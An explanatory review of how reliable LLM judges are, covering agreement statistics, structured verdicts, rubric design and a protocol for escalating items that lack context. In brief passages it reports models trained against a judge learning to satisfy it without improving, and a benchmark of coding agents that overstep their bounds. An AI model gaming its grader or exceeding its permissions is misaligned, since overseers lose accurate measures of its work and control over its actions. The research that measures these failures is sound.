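# How reliable language models are as judges, and when to show them more context

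## What an LLM judge is and how its reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades, compares or labels another model's output. Its prompt contains the output to be judged, called the item, and usually a list of criteria, called the rubric. The judge then gives a verdict. People use LLM judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write, such as advice, essays and explanations, has no answer key that an ordinary program could use to check it.

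### Three forms of judging

A judge may score a single output, choose between two outputs, or assign a label from a fixed set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical scoring prompt, in which the judge must give a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In its comparison prompt, the judge sees two responses to the same question and must say which is better.

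*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of both methods. Choosing between two outputs becomes laborious when many models compete, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring one output at a time avoids that, but the judge can miss small differences that would be clear side by side, and scores may change with a different judge model. Either kind of prompt can also include a reference answer, which can help considerably. On ten maths questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in 3 of 20 when the prompt included an answer that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand on its own.

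In safety work, a judge's verdict is usually a label. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the judge receives a user's request and a written safety policy and answers SAFE or UNSAFE. Some teams also have the judge label the model's reply. Choosing between two labels is often the easiest kind of verdict to get right.

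Suppose a judge must decide whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and the whole reply is "Yes, you can take two." The reply is harmless if the user asked about vitamin tablets, but dangerous if they asked about a prescription drug with a limit of one tablet a day. The judge needs to see the question to tell which, and if it is given only the reply (the excerpt), it can only guess. If most users ask about vitamins, a judge that always answers SAFE will usually be right, and its overall accuracy will look good until someone checks the prescription cases separately.

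A judge can also lack knowledge that appears nowhere in the conversation. Alloula and colleagues built a set of 194 English prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, close to when the training data of the judges they tested ends. They wrote the prompts so that anyone who did not know the new term would be unsure whether they were safe. Advice like "take two" also seems to be harder to judge than more obvious harms. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were more reliable at spotting overtly harmful content such as violence than at spotting problems in advice in regulated fields such as finance. It also found that different judges often disagreed about the same output.

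### What the verdicts are used for

Many benchmarks now depend on LLM judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sets of professional tasks in law, finance, science and consulting where a judge marks the answers against a rubric. Alloula and colleagues call judges the primary method for evaluating safety at scale. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates of how often a model misbehaves are used directly in decisions about whether to release it, and those estimates are usually counts of a judge's verdicts.

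*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that judges also supply the reward during training and pick the best of several candidate answers. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), reinforcement learning with a judge and a rubric has become a standard way to finish training a model on tasks without checkable answers. If this training runs long enough, the same paper reports, the model learns to satisfy the judge without writing better responses. A judge's mistakes can misplace a model in a benchmark ranking, and in training they can also teach the model to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

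### Repeating, agreeing and being right

Calling a judge "reliable" can mean that it gives the same verdict when asked twice, that its verdicts match those of people, or that its verdicts are correct. These are separate properties, and people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. A judge that labels "Yes, you can take two" SAFE on every run is perfectly repeatable, and human annotators who also see only the reply might well agree with it. Neither fact makes the reply safe for the patient with the prescription.

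Repeatability is the easiest to measure because it takes only the judge and some computing time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and had nine people score the same responses. One of the judges, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses. But its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. The people agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. Both models are weak judges by the standards of 2026, and the responses came from a very small model, so the 0.275 is little guide to how a strong judge would do. The study does show that a judge can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still agree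 poorly with people.

Agreement with people is a better test, though people can agree for bad reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that read only the surface form of two responses, without any information about their quality. They reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public label sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the best known of the five. Guessing would get about half. A judge could therefore match a fair share of the labels in such a set using surface cues alone.

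Chen and colleagues propose measuring a judge's stability and sensitivity together. Stability is how often a verdict stays the same when someone edits the item without changing anything relevant, such as by rewording it. Sensitivity is how often the verdict changes when a small edit alters the right answer, as when "may improve performance in this river basin" becomes "improves performance in all basins" and the evidence covers only one basin. A judge that returned the same verdict for everything would score perfectly on stability and zero on sensitivity. Across seven judges asked to spot scientific claims that go beyond their evidence, with stability held at 90% or more, stability was 94.5% and sensitivity only 31.9%. This is one narrow task, chosen because small edits to it are easy to define, and the size of the gap may differ on other tasks.

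Testing whether a judge is right requires labels that don't depend on taste. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, from hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They sampled several answers to each question from one strong model, GPT-4o, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because both answers came from the same model, they differ little in style, and a judge has to work out which one is correct. In 2024, many strong judges, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance on JudgeBench.

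Reliability statistics from educational testing can't replace trusted labels, though they save money by needing only the judge's own verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that one common statistic, KR-20, describes the set of answers at least as much as the judge. KR-20 measures how consistently the items on a test correlate with one another. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark constructed short answers against checklists of ten points, with the correct marks known in advance. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's marks and 0.5231 on the correct marks, so a marker that made no errors would have got almost the same coefficient as the judge, which erred on 4.7% of the points. In simulations, Zhu could move the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how much the answers varied in quality, with the judge's error rate held fixed.

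### One table of 100 outputs

Even with labels in hand, the choice of summary figure matters a great deal. Suppose a judge and a careful human reviewer each pass or fail the same 100 outputs, with these results:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 80 + 5 = 85 outputs, so raw agreement is 85%. But both pass most outputs, and two raters who do that will often agree by chance. If they gave verdicts at random while keeping their pass rates of 92% for the judge and 83% for the human, they would both pass an output 0.92 × 0.83 = 76.4% of the time and both fail it 0.08 × 0.17 = 1.4% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 77.7%.

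Cohen's kappa is the standard correction. It takes the agreement achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.777) / (1 − 0.777), or 0.33. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so this judge's agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

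Kappa shows that there is a problem but not which errors the judge makes. Splitting the outputs by the human's label, and treating that label as correct for now, shows where the errors are. Of the 83 outputs that deserved to pass, the judge passed 80, a true positive rate of 96.4%. Of the 17 that deserved to fail, it failed 5 and passed 12, a true negative rate of 29.4%. A judge that passed every output would have agreed with the human 83% of the time, only two percentage points less than this one, without catching any of the bad outputs.

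The weakness also distorts comparisons between models. Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap between two models' failure rates equals the true gap multiplied by a fixed factor, which is the judge's true positive rate plus its true negative rate minus one. For the judge in the table, the factor is 0.26, so a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as a gap of about 5.

Another drawback of raw agreement and kappa is that both depend on how common failures are in the batch. If the same judge, with the same two rates, grades a batch in which only 2 outputs in 100 deserve to fail, raw agreement rises to 95% and kappa drops to 0.17. In a batch that is half failures, raw agreement is 63% and kappa is 0.26. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on violations that involved reading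 files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. Raw agreement on those two was high, but a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down to about zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, includes a milder case. Across ten studies, the kappa between judges and human experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, and the study with the lowest kappa had a raw agreement of 80%.

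Collot and colleagues raise a different objection to kappa, that it treats the two raters as equals. If the judge and the human in the table above are swapped, kappa stays at 0.33, even though the judge is now too strict instead of too lax. For someone who has labels they trust, it is more useful to know the judge's separate accuracy rates on good and bad outputs. The average of the two, known as balanced accuracy, does not change with the mix of good and bad outputs. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses were real violations. One judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while another caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Anyone worried mainly about missed violations would surely prefer the first.

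A judge with a low overall error rate can still make one kind of error much more often than the other. The judge in Zhu's experiment had an overall error rate of 4.7%, but it wrongly rejected 0.1% of the points that were present and wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent.

### What MT-Bench found in 2023

The case for trusting LLM judges began with a measure of how often they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in areas from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. They gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better, and asked GPT-4 to judge the same pairs. Agreement was the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

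On the first turn, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted as a third possible verdict, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for pairs of chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100% when one was far better. When experts who had disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its reasoning, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

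This result was striking for its time, and it made the use of LLM judges respectable. It showed that GPT-4 could serve as one more graduate-student rater in judging which of two answers people prefer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety. The 85% figure also excludes every pair on which GPT-4 declared a tie or contradicted itself when the answers were swapped, and these pairs account for over a third of the votes.

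Later work has repeated the comparison using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the benchmark's LLM judges on three scores. The kappa between judge and experts was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, each within the range of agreement among the experts themselves. On a well-defined task, then, a judge can still pass the test that GPT-4 passed in 2023, even when agreement is corrected for chance.

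### The audit of 21 judges

The largest check so far is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), which collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. It tested 21 judges from nine providers, the newest released in March 2026. The items came from MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with expert votes), JudgeBench (350 pairs with a right answer) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response). The study measured agreement, repeatability, and the effects of answer order and length. Every judge used the same comparison prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The researchers also switched off or reduced built-in reasoning in the models that have it, to put all the judges on the same footing, so the results may understate what those models can do when they reason first.

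On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human votes 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than its raw agreement, and Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

The warning is sound, but the size of the drop may mislead, because the raw figure leaves out the items that people called a tie, while kappa appears to count them. Correction for chance cannot explain the whole gap. If agreement with ties included were 85% and the three verdicts were equally likely, kappa would be about 0.78. The 2023 figures suggest that ties explain the rest. GPT-4's agreement with ties included was 66%, which gives a kappa of 0.49 on the same assumption, within the range the audit found. So perhaps half the drop comes from counting the ties. On RewardBench, where every pair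 has a winner, the average drop was only about 10 points.

By the same rough calculation, two of the human experts from 2023, who agreed 63% of the time with ties included, would have had a kappa of about 0.45 with each other. That is near the middle of the range for the 21 judges. People's votes on these questions are noisy, and no judge can agree with them much better than they agree with each other, so a low MT-Bench kappa doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is poor.

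That may be why MT-Bench barely separates strong judges from weak ones. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on it. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, the same three scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. Across all 21 judges, kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and the best judge there, Claude Opus 4.6, picked the correct answer about 96% of the time. Judges have improved a lot since 2024 on questions of fact, but MT-Bench scores alone don't show it.

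A judge that ranks well on one benchmark can rank poorly on another. Norman and colleagues report rank changes of up to 14 places in their abstract, but in their full list Llama 3.3 70B drops 15, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by four places or more. Some of this movement occurs because the judges' scores are so close. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 kappa on average, so a trivial difference can change a judge's rank by several places. Llama's fall is too large to explain that way, and reflects that it was good at predicting which answer people would like but poor at identifying which one was true.

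The audit also shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge tested, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest, at 0.289.

### Four views on what to do

There are four main views on how to get reliable verdicts. The first is that a good judge will get most items right from the excerpt alone if it has a precise rubric and a closed set of labels in fixed fields (a structured verdict). The second is that the judge should be allowed to answer that the excerpt isn't enough to decide, as with the two tablets, and then judge again with the full dialogue. The third is that the judge should see the full dialogue from the start, much as Zheng and colleagues ended up doing with their two-turn questions. The fourth is that the judge will make some errors whatever it sees, so whoever relies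 on the verdicts should have people label a sample of the items, measure the judge's error rates on it, and correct the totals accordingly.

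## First view: a well-specified verdict is enough

People who hold the first view think that most of a judge's errors come from its prompt. "Is this reply safe?" doesn't specify which harms count or how to treat a reply that omits something important. Two careful people could therefore label "Yes, you can take two" differently without either making a mistake. A judge given the same prompt has to fill in the missing criteria, and may fill them in differently for the next reply.

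The remedy is to settle these points in advance and write them down. A medical team might adopt the rule that any reply approving a dose is unsafe unless it names the product or states its limit. "Yes, you can take two" breaks this rule, and the judge can mark it unsafe from the reply alone. The rule will also fail some harmless replies about vitamins. A team that fears an overdose more than a false alarm may deliberately accept these errors.

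### A structured verdict for the two tablets

With the rule written, the team can ask for the verdict in fixed fields:

| Field | What the judge returns |
|---|---|
| Evidence | "you can take two" |
| Criterion | Dose rule: a reply that approves a dose must name the product or state its limit |
| Reason | The reply approves two of something but gives no product name and no limit. |
| Label | UNSAFE (the only alternative is SAFE) |

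The evidence field must contain words copied from the item, so a simple program can check that they appear there. This catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that are irrelevant.

Naming the criterion makes it harder for the judge to answer from an overall impression instead. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge doing this. A user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant's hidden instructions told it not to reveal such keys or the rule protecting them. The assistant refused, but cited the rule. The judge was then asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It answered yes because the assistant had correctly kept the key secret, even though citing the rule disclosed part of those instructions.

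The closed set of labels stops the judge from giving an in-between answer. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) asked judges whether two statements were "similar" or "not_similar". Several models, including GPT-4o-mini, sometimes answered "somewhat_similar", which a program expecting one of two labels can't use.

The reason gives a human reviewer something to compare with the label, and a length limit makes the judge less likely to run out of space before reaching a verdict. Biskupski and Kleber's more detailed prompts come close to the table above. They require an explanation of at most 50 words that mentions the important parts of the response and any rule it broke, followed by the label.

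### Getting a label that a program can read

Without fixed fields, a program has to find the verdict in ordinary prose. The program in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries six patterns in turn. If the first five fail, it takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the text. A judge that ended with "it would be incorrect to reject this answer" could therefore be recorded as rejecting it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, is stricter and counts ambiguous or conflicting verdicts as invalid. It also reports separately how often a judge followed the requested format exactly and how often it gave a usable verdict, since a judge can ignore the format and still answer clearly.

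Biskupski and Kleber tested how well 37 models followed four formats when the prompt only asked for them. The formats were a verdict at the end of the text, a verdict in double brackets, JSON (a standard notation for named fields) somewhere in the response, and JSON alone. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put the verdict in double brackets and included valid JSON somewhere in the response. Only a few consistently returned JSON alone, and results were uneven when the verdict had to come at the end. Each model judged only 15 items in this test, and most of the models are now old. The result still suggests that a program should look for the JSON inside the response and ignore any text around it.

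A stronger method is to enforce the format with software. The team writes a schema, a formal description of the fields and the values each can take. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software blocks any token that would break the schema, so the model can only write a permitted label.

The judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a study of leaderboards, at first compared two answers and gave a verdict of A, B or tie in free text. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had no readable verdict, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no such failures. Partway through the study, Ayyagari enforced a schema with an explanation followed by a verdict, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge on every benchmark.

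The result is good evidence for enforcing a schema, but the 24% failure rate is not typical of free-text judging. Ayyagari set Gemini's reasoning budget to the minimum and attributes the failures to runaway repetition that reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict. It is also unclear why the schema helped so much, because the model could have repeated itself inside the explanation field until it hit the same limit.

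Enforcement can also fail without anyone noticing. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested enforcement with prompts that asked for something the schema forbade. Under one of Google's bulk-request settings, 0 of 20 responses followed the schema, while under another documented setting all 20 did. Simple checks that asked only for a score had passed under both settings. After Han and Kim fixed the problem, only 27 of their 129,770 requests were left without a readable verdict. Unreadable verdicts are therefore largely a solved problem for current models, provided the team tests its own setup.

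But a permitted label doesn't show that the judge reached a decision. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small open models which of two responses was better and used software to force the first token to be a label. Without this constraint, three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs in the harder of the two benchmarks, even though the prompt asked for a single character. On 924 such pairs, the forced label was nearly always the one for the response shown first. Swapping the responses reversed the forced verdict on 89.7% of pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write out its answer.

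The judges were close to guessing on these pairs under either method, so forcing the label hardly changed their accuracy, but it did hide that they were undecided. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose five judges all answer in a schema, lists less position bias as one benefit of structured output. A schema that puts the label first may not bring that benefit.

### Whether the reason should come before the label

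Asking the judge for its reason before its label, as in the table above, lets the label depend on the reason, because a model writes in sequence. If the label comes first, the reason may only defend a choice the judge has already made. The order may matter less for models with built-in reasoning, which can work through an item before they fill in any field.

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should give its verdict before or after its reasons. Biskupski and Kleber found that putting the verdict first was slightly worse on average, especially for smaller models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two open models, one small and one medium-sized, check medical and scientific answers against one criterion at a time. Putting the verdict first was more accurate in five of eight settings than giving the reason first or giving no reason. Zhang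 and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict.

Two features of that study are reasons not to copy its preferred order, verdict-first, in safety work. The labels it treats as correct came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so they may contain errors those models share. Verdict-first also led the judge to accept more bad answers, as well as more good ones, than reason-first did. In seven of eight settings, the written reasons matched the verdicts more often when the verdict came first, but we would expect that if the judge were justifying a choice it had already made. Where wrongly accepting a reply is the more serious error, reason-first seems the better default, though a team with labelled items can easily test both.

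### Two labels or a scale

The right number of labels depends on what the verdicts are for. Zhang and colleagues also compared true/false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. Scores lowered the medium-sized judge's accuracy in all four settings and raised the small judge's in three of four. When they used the verdicts to train other models, scores gave better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, probably because scores separated answers that a true/false judge would treat as equal.

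*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such ties occur. Three judges rated about 15,400 responses, roughly four per prompt, to pick the best ones as training data. When the judges could only answer ACCEPT or REJECT, two or more responses tied for the top rating on 77% to 78% of prompts, so the final choice was random. On a scale from 0 to 100, such ties occurred on 40% to 47% of prompts. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five, and the scale distinguished about as many levels as 7 to 12 equally used scores would.

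These results matter for ranking, which needs fine distinctions. Deciding whether to block "Yes, you can take two" requires only a yes or a no. If the judge gave a score of 65 instead, someone would also have to choose a cut-off.

### What a precise rubric adds

How useful the fields are depends on the criteria behind them. *GIM* lists four common design rules for rubric items: each should be clear, test one thing, be something a judge can mark as met or unmet, and not depend on the other items. In a small test in *iRULER* (2026), a judge with a rubric agreed more closely with two expert essay raters than a judge without one. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.88 with the rubric and 0.76 without it.

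The research organisation RAND tested whether more elaborate rubrics do better still. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), five models graded school essays, attempts to make chatbots produce harmful content, written biology answers and transcripts of AI agents ordering DNA. The simplest method put the whole rubric in one prompt. Other methods split the rubric into parts, had a model rewrite it, or tuned the prompt automatically on artificial examples. The researchers measured the average distance between each grade and the expert grade, after putting all the scales on a common range. For GPT-4.1, the errors were:

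| Task | Single rubric | Rubric split into parts | Rubric rewritten by a model | Automatically tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful content | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA ordering | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

RAND's headline result is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That range comes from comparisons with weaker judges that used essentially the same rubric (Prometheus, an older specialised model, and the small GPT-4.1 nano), so it shows the advantage of a stronger model and is little evidence about the rubric. The table is better evidence about method. The single rubric did about as well as the best alternative on essays and biology answers, and far better on the other two tasks.

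The rewritten rubric failed badly on harmful content. Four of the five models had almost identical errors with it (0.436 or 0.437), which suggests that the new wording pushed them towards the same answers. Dev and colleagues conclude that teams should start with the plain rubric. But the rubrics in the study were already good, since experts had written or applied them before it began. The result is a reason not to elaborate a good rubric, but a team with a vague one may still gain from rewriting it.

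### Checking items one at a time

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence that judges do well when the question is precise. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing one rubric criterion with a long research report or a record of a coding agent's work. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and then resolved their disagreements. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the best judge of coding, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the same final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as the people who did the labelling.

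The researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or unverifiable, including some that depended on missing information. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of well-specified questions, but it leaves out cases like the two tablets.

RuVerBench also gives a reason to doubt that vague questions cause most of the remaining errors. Among three leading models, the average overlap between the sets of errors was only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. If a few badly worded criteria were to blame, strong judges would tend to fail on the same items. Some judges gave credit for partly meeting a requirement, while others added requirements that the rubric didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and more permissive about research reports.

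Changing the prompt affected these tendencies unpredictably. Telling judges to require explicit and complete satisfaction improved Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points on coding but worsened Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2 points. These figures are rough because they come from a fifth of the benchmark, but they suggest that a team should test a prompt on the judge it plans to use.

Teams can save money by asking about several criteria in one call. On research reports, this made little difference to accuracy. On coding records, which averaged 49,000 tokens, every tested judge did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with much shorter answers. Checking all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller judge more likely to accept everything. In RAND's tests on biology answers,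 checking item by item cut error from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the weaker models, but slightly raised it for GPT-4.1. Separate calls seem most worthwhile when the judge is weak or the evidence is long and scattered.

Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that this helped, especially on coding, and that most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting averages out run-to-run noise, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Asking the judge to review its own verdict is a poor substitute. When Biskupski and Kleber tried it with six models, nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse.

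### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Han and Kim challenge the first view most directly. They tested whether a team can repair a rubric without human labels. They had five judges from three companies apply each part of a rubric to a small set of items, then picked the parts on which the judges disagreed most. A language model rewrote those parts using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other parts.

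On a set of news summaries, the repair raised agreement among the judges, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for more than two raters, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the undisputed parts instead gave 0.572, so choosing the disputed parts mattered. Agreement with human experts did not improve. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, was 0.501 before the repair and 0.494 after it. The uncertainty in that comparison allows for a gain of about 0.02 at most. Rewriting the undisputed parts gave a slightly higher tau, 0.516, but that difference could be due to chance.

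The repair had no clear effect on either kind of agreement for medical conversations or casual dialogue. Only 15% of the medical test items involved a rewritten criterion, so any effect there would have been hard to detect.

Han and Kim's explanation is that disagreement shows where a rubric is ambiguous but not which reading the human experts intended. Suppose a rubric requires replies about medicine to be "appropriately cautious", and judges split over "Yes, you can take two". A model could clarify the phrase to mean that replies must not encourage exceeding a stated limit. The reply states no limit, so all five judges might agree that it is SAFE, but a pharmacist who wanted every dose tied to a named product would call it UNSAFE.

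One case from their preliminary checks shows an error that no schema could catch. Under one criterion for medical chatbots, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a made-up test item, the user said which desk held a document and asked where to collect it, and the response asked the user which desk it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response asked follow-up questions and so should fail. But it set the field "criteria_met" to true, reasoning that "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, without giving a reason.

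Haiku's output was valid JSON with a permitted label, and its reason was sound until the last step. Han and Kim describe the explanation as coming before the label, but the label comes first in the output they print. In either order, the field name was ambiguous, because "met" could mean that the response passed or that it did what the criterion describes. Labels such as SAFE and UNSAFE avoid this ambiguity. The written reason still let a person see what had gone wrong, which was impossible with GPT-6 Luna's bare score.

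### Revising the rubric against expert labels

Defenders of the first view can accept this finding and change the procedure. The judges' disagreements still show which criteria need work, and experts can then settle what each one should mean by labelling a small set of examples. Han and Kim recommend this themselves. In the tablet example, the pharmacist would label a few dozen disputed replies, and the team would rewrite the dose rule to match. They would then use newly labelled replies to test whether the new rule made the judge agree with the pharmacist more often.

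This is a sensible reply, but Han and Kim did not test it. The indirect evidence is encouraging. RAND's best results came from rubrics that experts had already used. In an earlier study by Huynh and colleagues, which Han and Kim cite, adding representative examples to a rubric tended to raise agreement with people, while making the rubric more complex lowered it. Han and Kim also cite CalibratedRubric, which discards disputed criteria instead of rewriting them and did raise agreement with human labels. Discarding criteria is risky in safety work, though, because an important criterion can be hard to apply.

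Expert labels can't help when the excerpt lacks the fact that decides the case. Suppose 100 users receive the reply "Yes, you can take two", 90 of them after asking about vitamins and 10 after asking about the prescription drug. A judge that sees only the reply has to give all 100 the same label. It rejects them all under the dose rule, including the 90 harmless replies, and accepts them all under a laxer rule, including the 10 dangerous ones. Its balanced accuracy is 50% either way. Rewriting the rubric can change which error the judge makes, but to separate the two groups, the judge needs to see the question or at least have a label for requesting it.

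## Second view: the judge should be able to ask for more context

The second view is that the judge should have a third label for cases where the excerpt isn't enough to decide. In the last example, the judge sees only "Yes, you can take two", so it could return that label for all 100 users. A program would then show it what each user had asked. This would take 100 extra readings to find 10 dangerous replies, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong verdict would be.

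### When to withhold a verdict

Engineers faced this choice long before language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition analysed classifiers that may decline to classify an input, an arrangement called the reject option. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, cite Chow for the principle that the decision should weigh the cost of a wrong verdict against the cost of escalating, which means passing the item on for another look. In its simplest form, the rule is to escalate when

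chance that the verdict is wrong > cost of escalating / cost of a wrong verdict

Suppose a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as an escalation. The limit is then 1/20, or 5%. A judge that knew how often users ask about the prescription drug would put the chance of error for SAFE at 10%, so it should escalate all 100 replies. If a wrong verdict were only five times as bad, the limit would be 20%, and the judge should pass all 100, including the 10 dangerous ones. The rule assumes that the second look is always right. If it is sometimes wrong, the limit rises by its error rate, because escalating is only worthwhile when it makes an error less likely.

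A stricter limit leaves more items undecided. Coverage is the share of items that get a verdict, and risk is the error rate among those items. Neither figure means much alone, since a judge could reach a very low risk by deciding only the easiest tenth of its items.

### Two triggers and three destinations

The judge can trigger an escalation by choosing the third label, which requests more context. The team can also set a confidence threshold, and a program then escalates every verdict whose confidence falls below it.

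A context request can name what is missing, but only if the judge detects the gap. A confidence threshold works even when the judge doesn't detect the gap, as long as its confidence drops. But a low confidence score doesn't show whether the judge lacks the user's question or has the question and can't work out the answer.

Confidence doesn't always drop when evidence is missing. Li and colleagues asked three judges to spot responses with invented claims: two ordinary LLM judges and Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. When the judges could compare a summary with its source document, they matched the human labels about 69% of the time. On 200 general responses with no reference document, they matched between 53.5% and 56%, where guessing would get 50%. The two sets of responses differ in other ways, so the missing document may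 not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The judges' average confidence on the general responses was still between 91% and 96%, and Jev was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold could not have separated its correct verdicts from its mistakes. A team that relies on confidence alone may therefore miss the cases that need context. Letting judges ask for context helps only if they ask when they need it.

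An escalated item can go to the same judge with more context, to a stronger judge, or to a person. The right choice depends on why the judgment is in doubt. Even a stronger judge can't determine what the user asked about if it sees only "Yes, you can take two". The full dialogue won't help a judge that can't follow a mathematical proof. If careful people disagree about what the rubric requires, someone with authority over the rubric has to decide.

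### The two-round protocol

For safety labels, the whole procedure could run as follows.

1. The judge receives the rubric and the excerpt. It must return SAFE, UNSAFE or NEEDS_CONTEXT. If it chooses NEEDS_CONTEXT, it must also fill in a field naming what is missing, such as "which product the user asked about".
2. A program records the SAFE and UNSAFE verdicts as final. If the team has set a confidence threshold, the program escalates any verdict that falls below it.
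3. For each escalated item, the judge receives the full dialogue and the same rubric. It must now return SAFE, UNSAFE or CANNOT_DECIDE.
4. A person decides the items that are still undecided, with the dialogue and the judge's note on what was missing.

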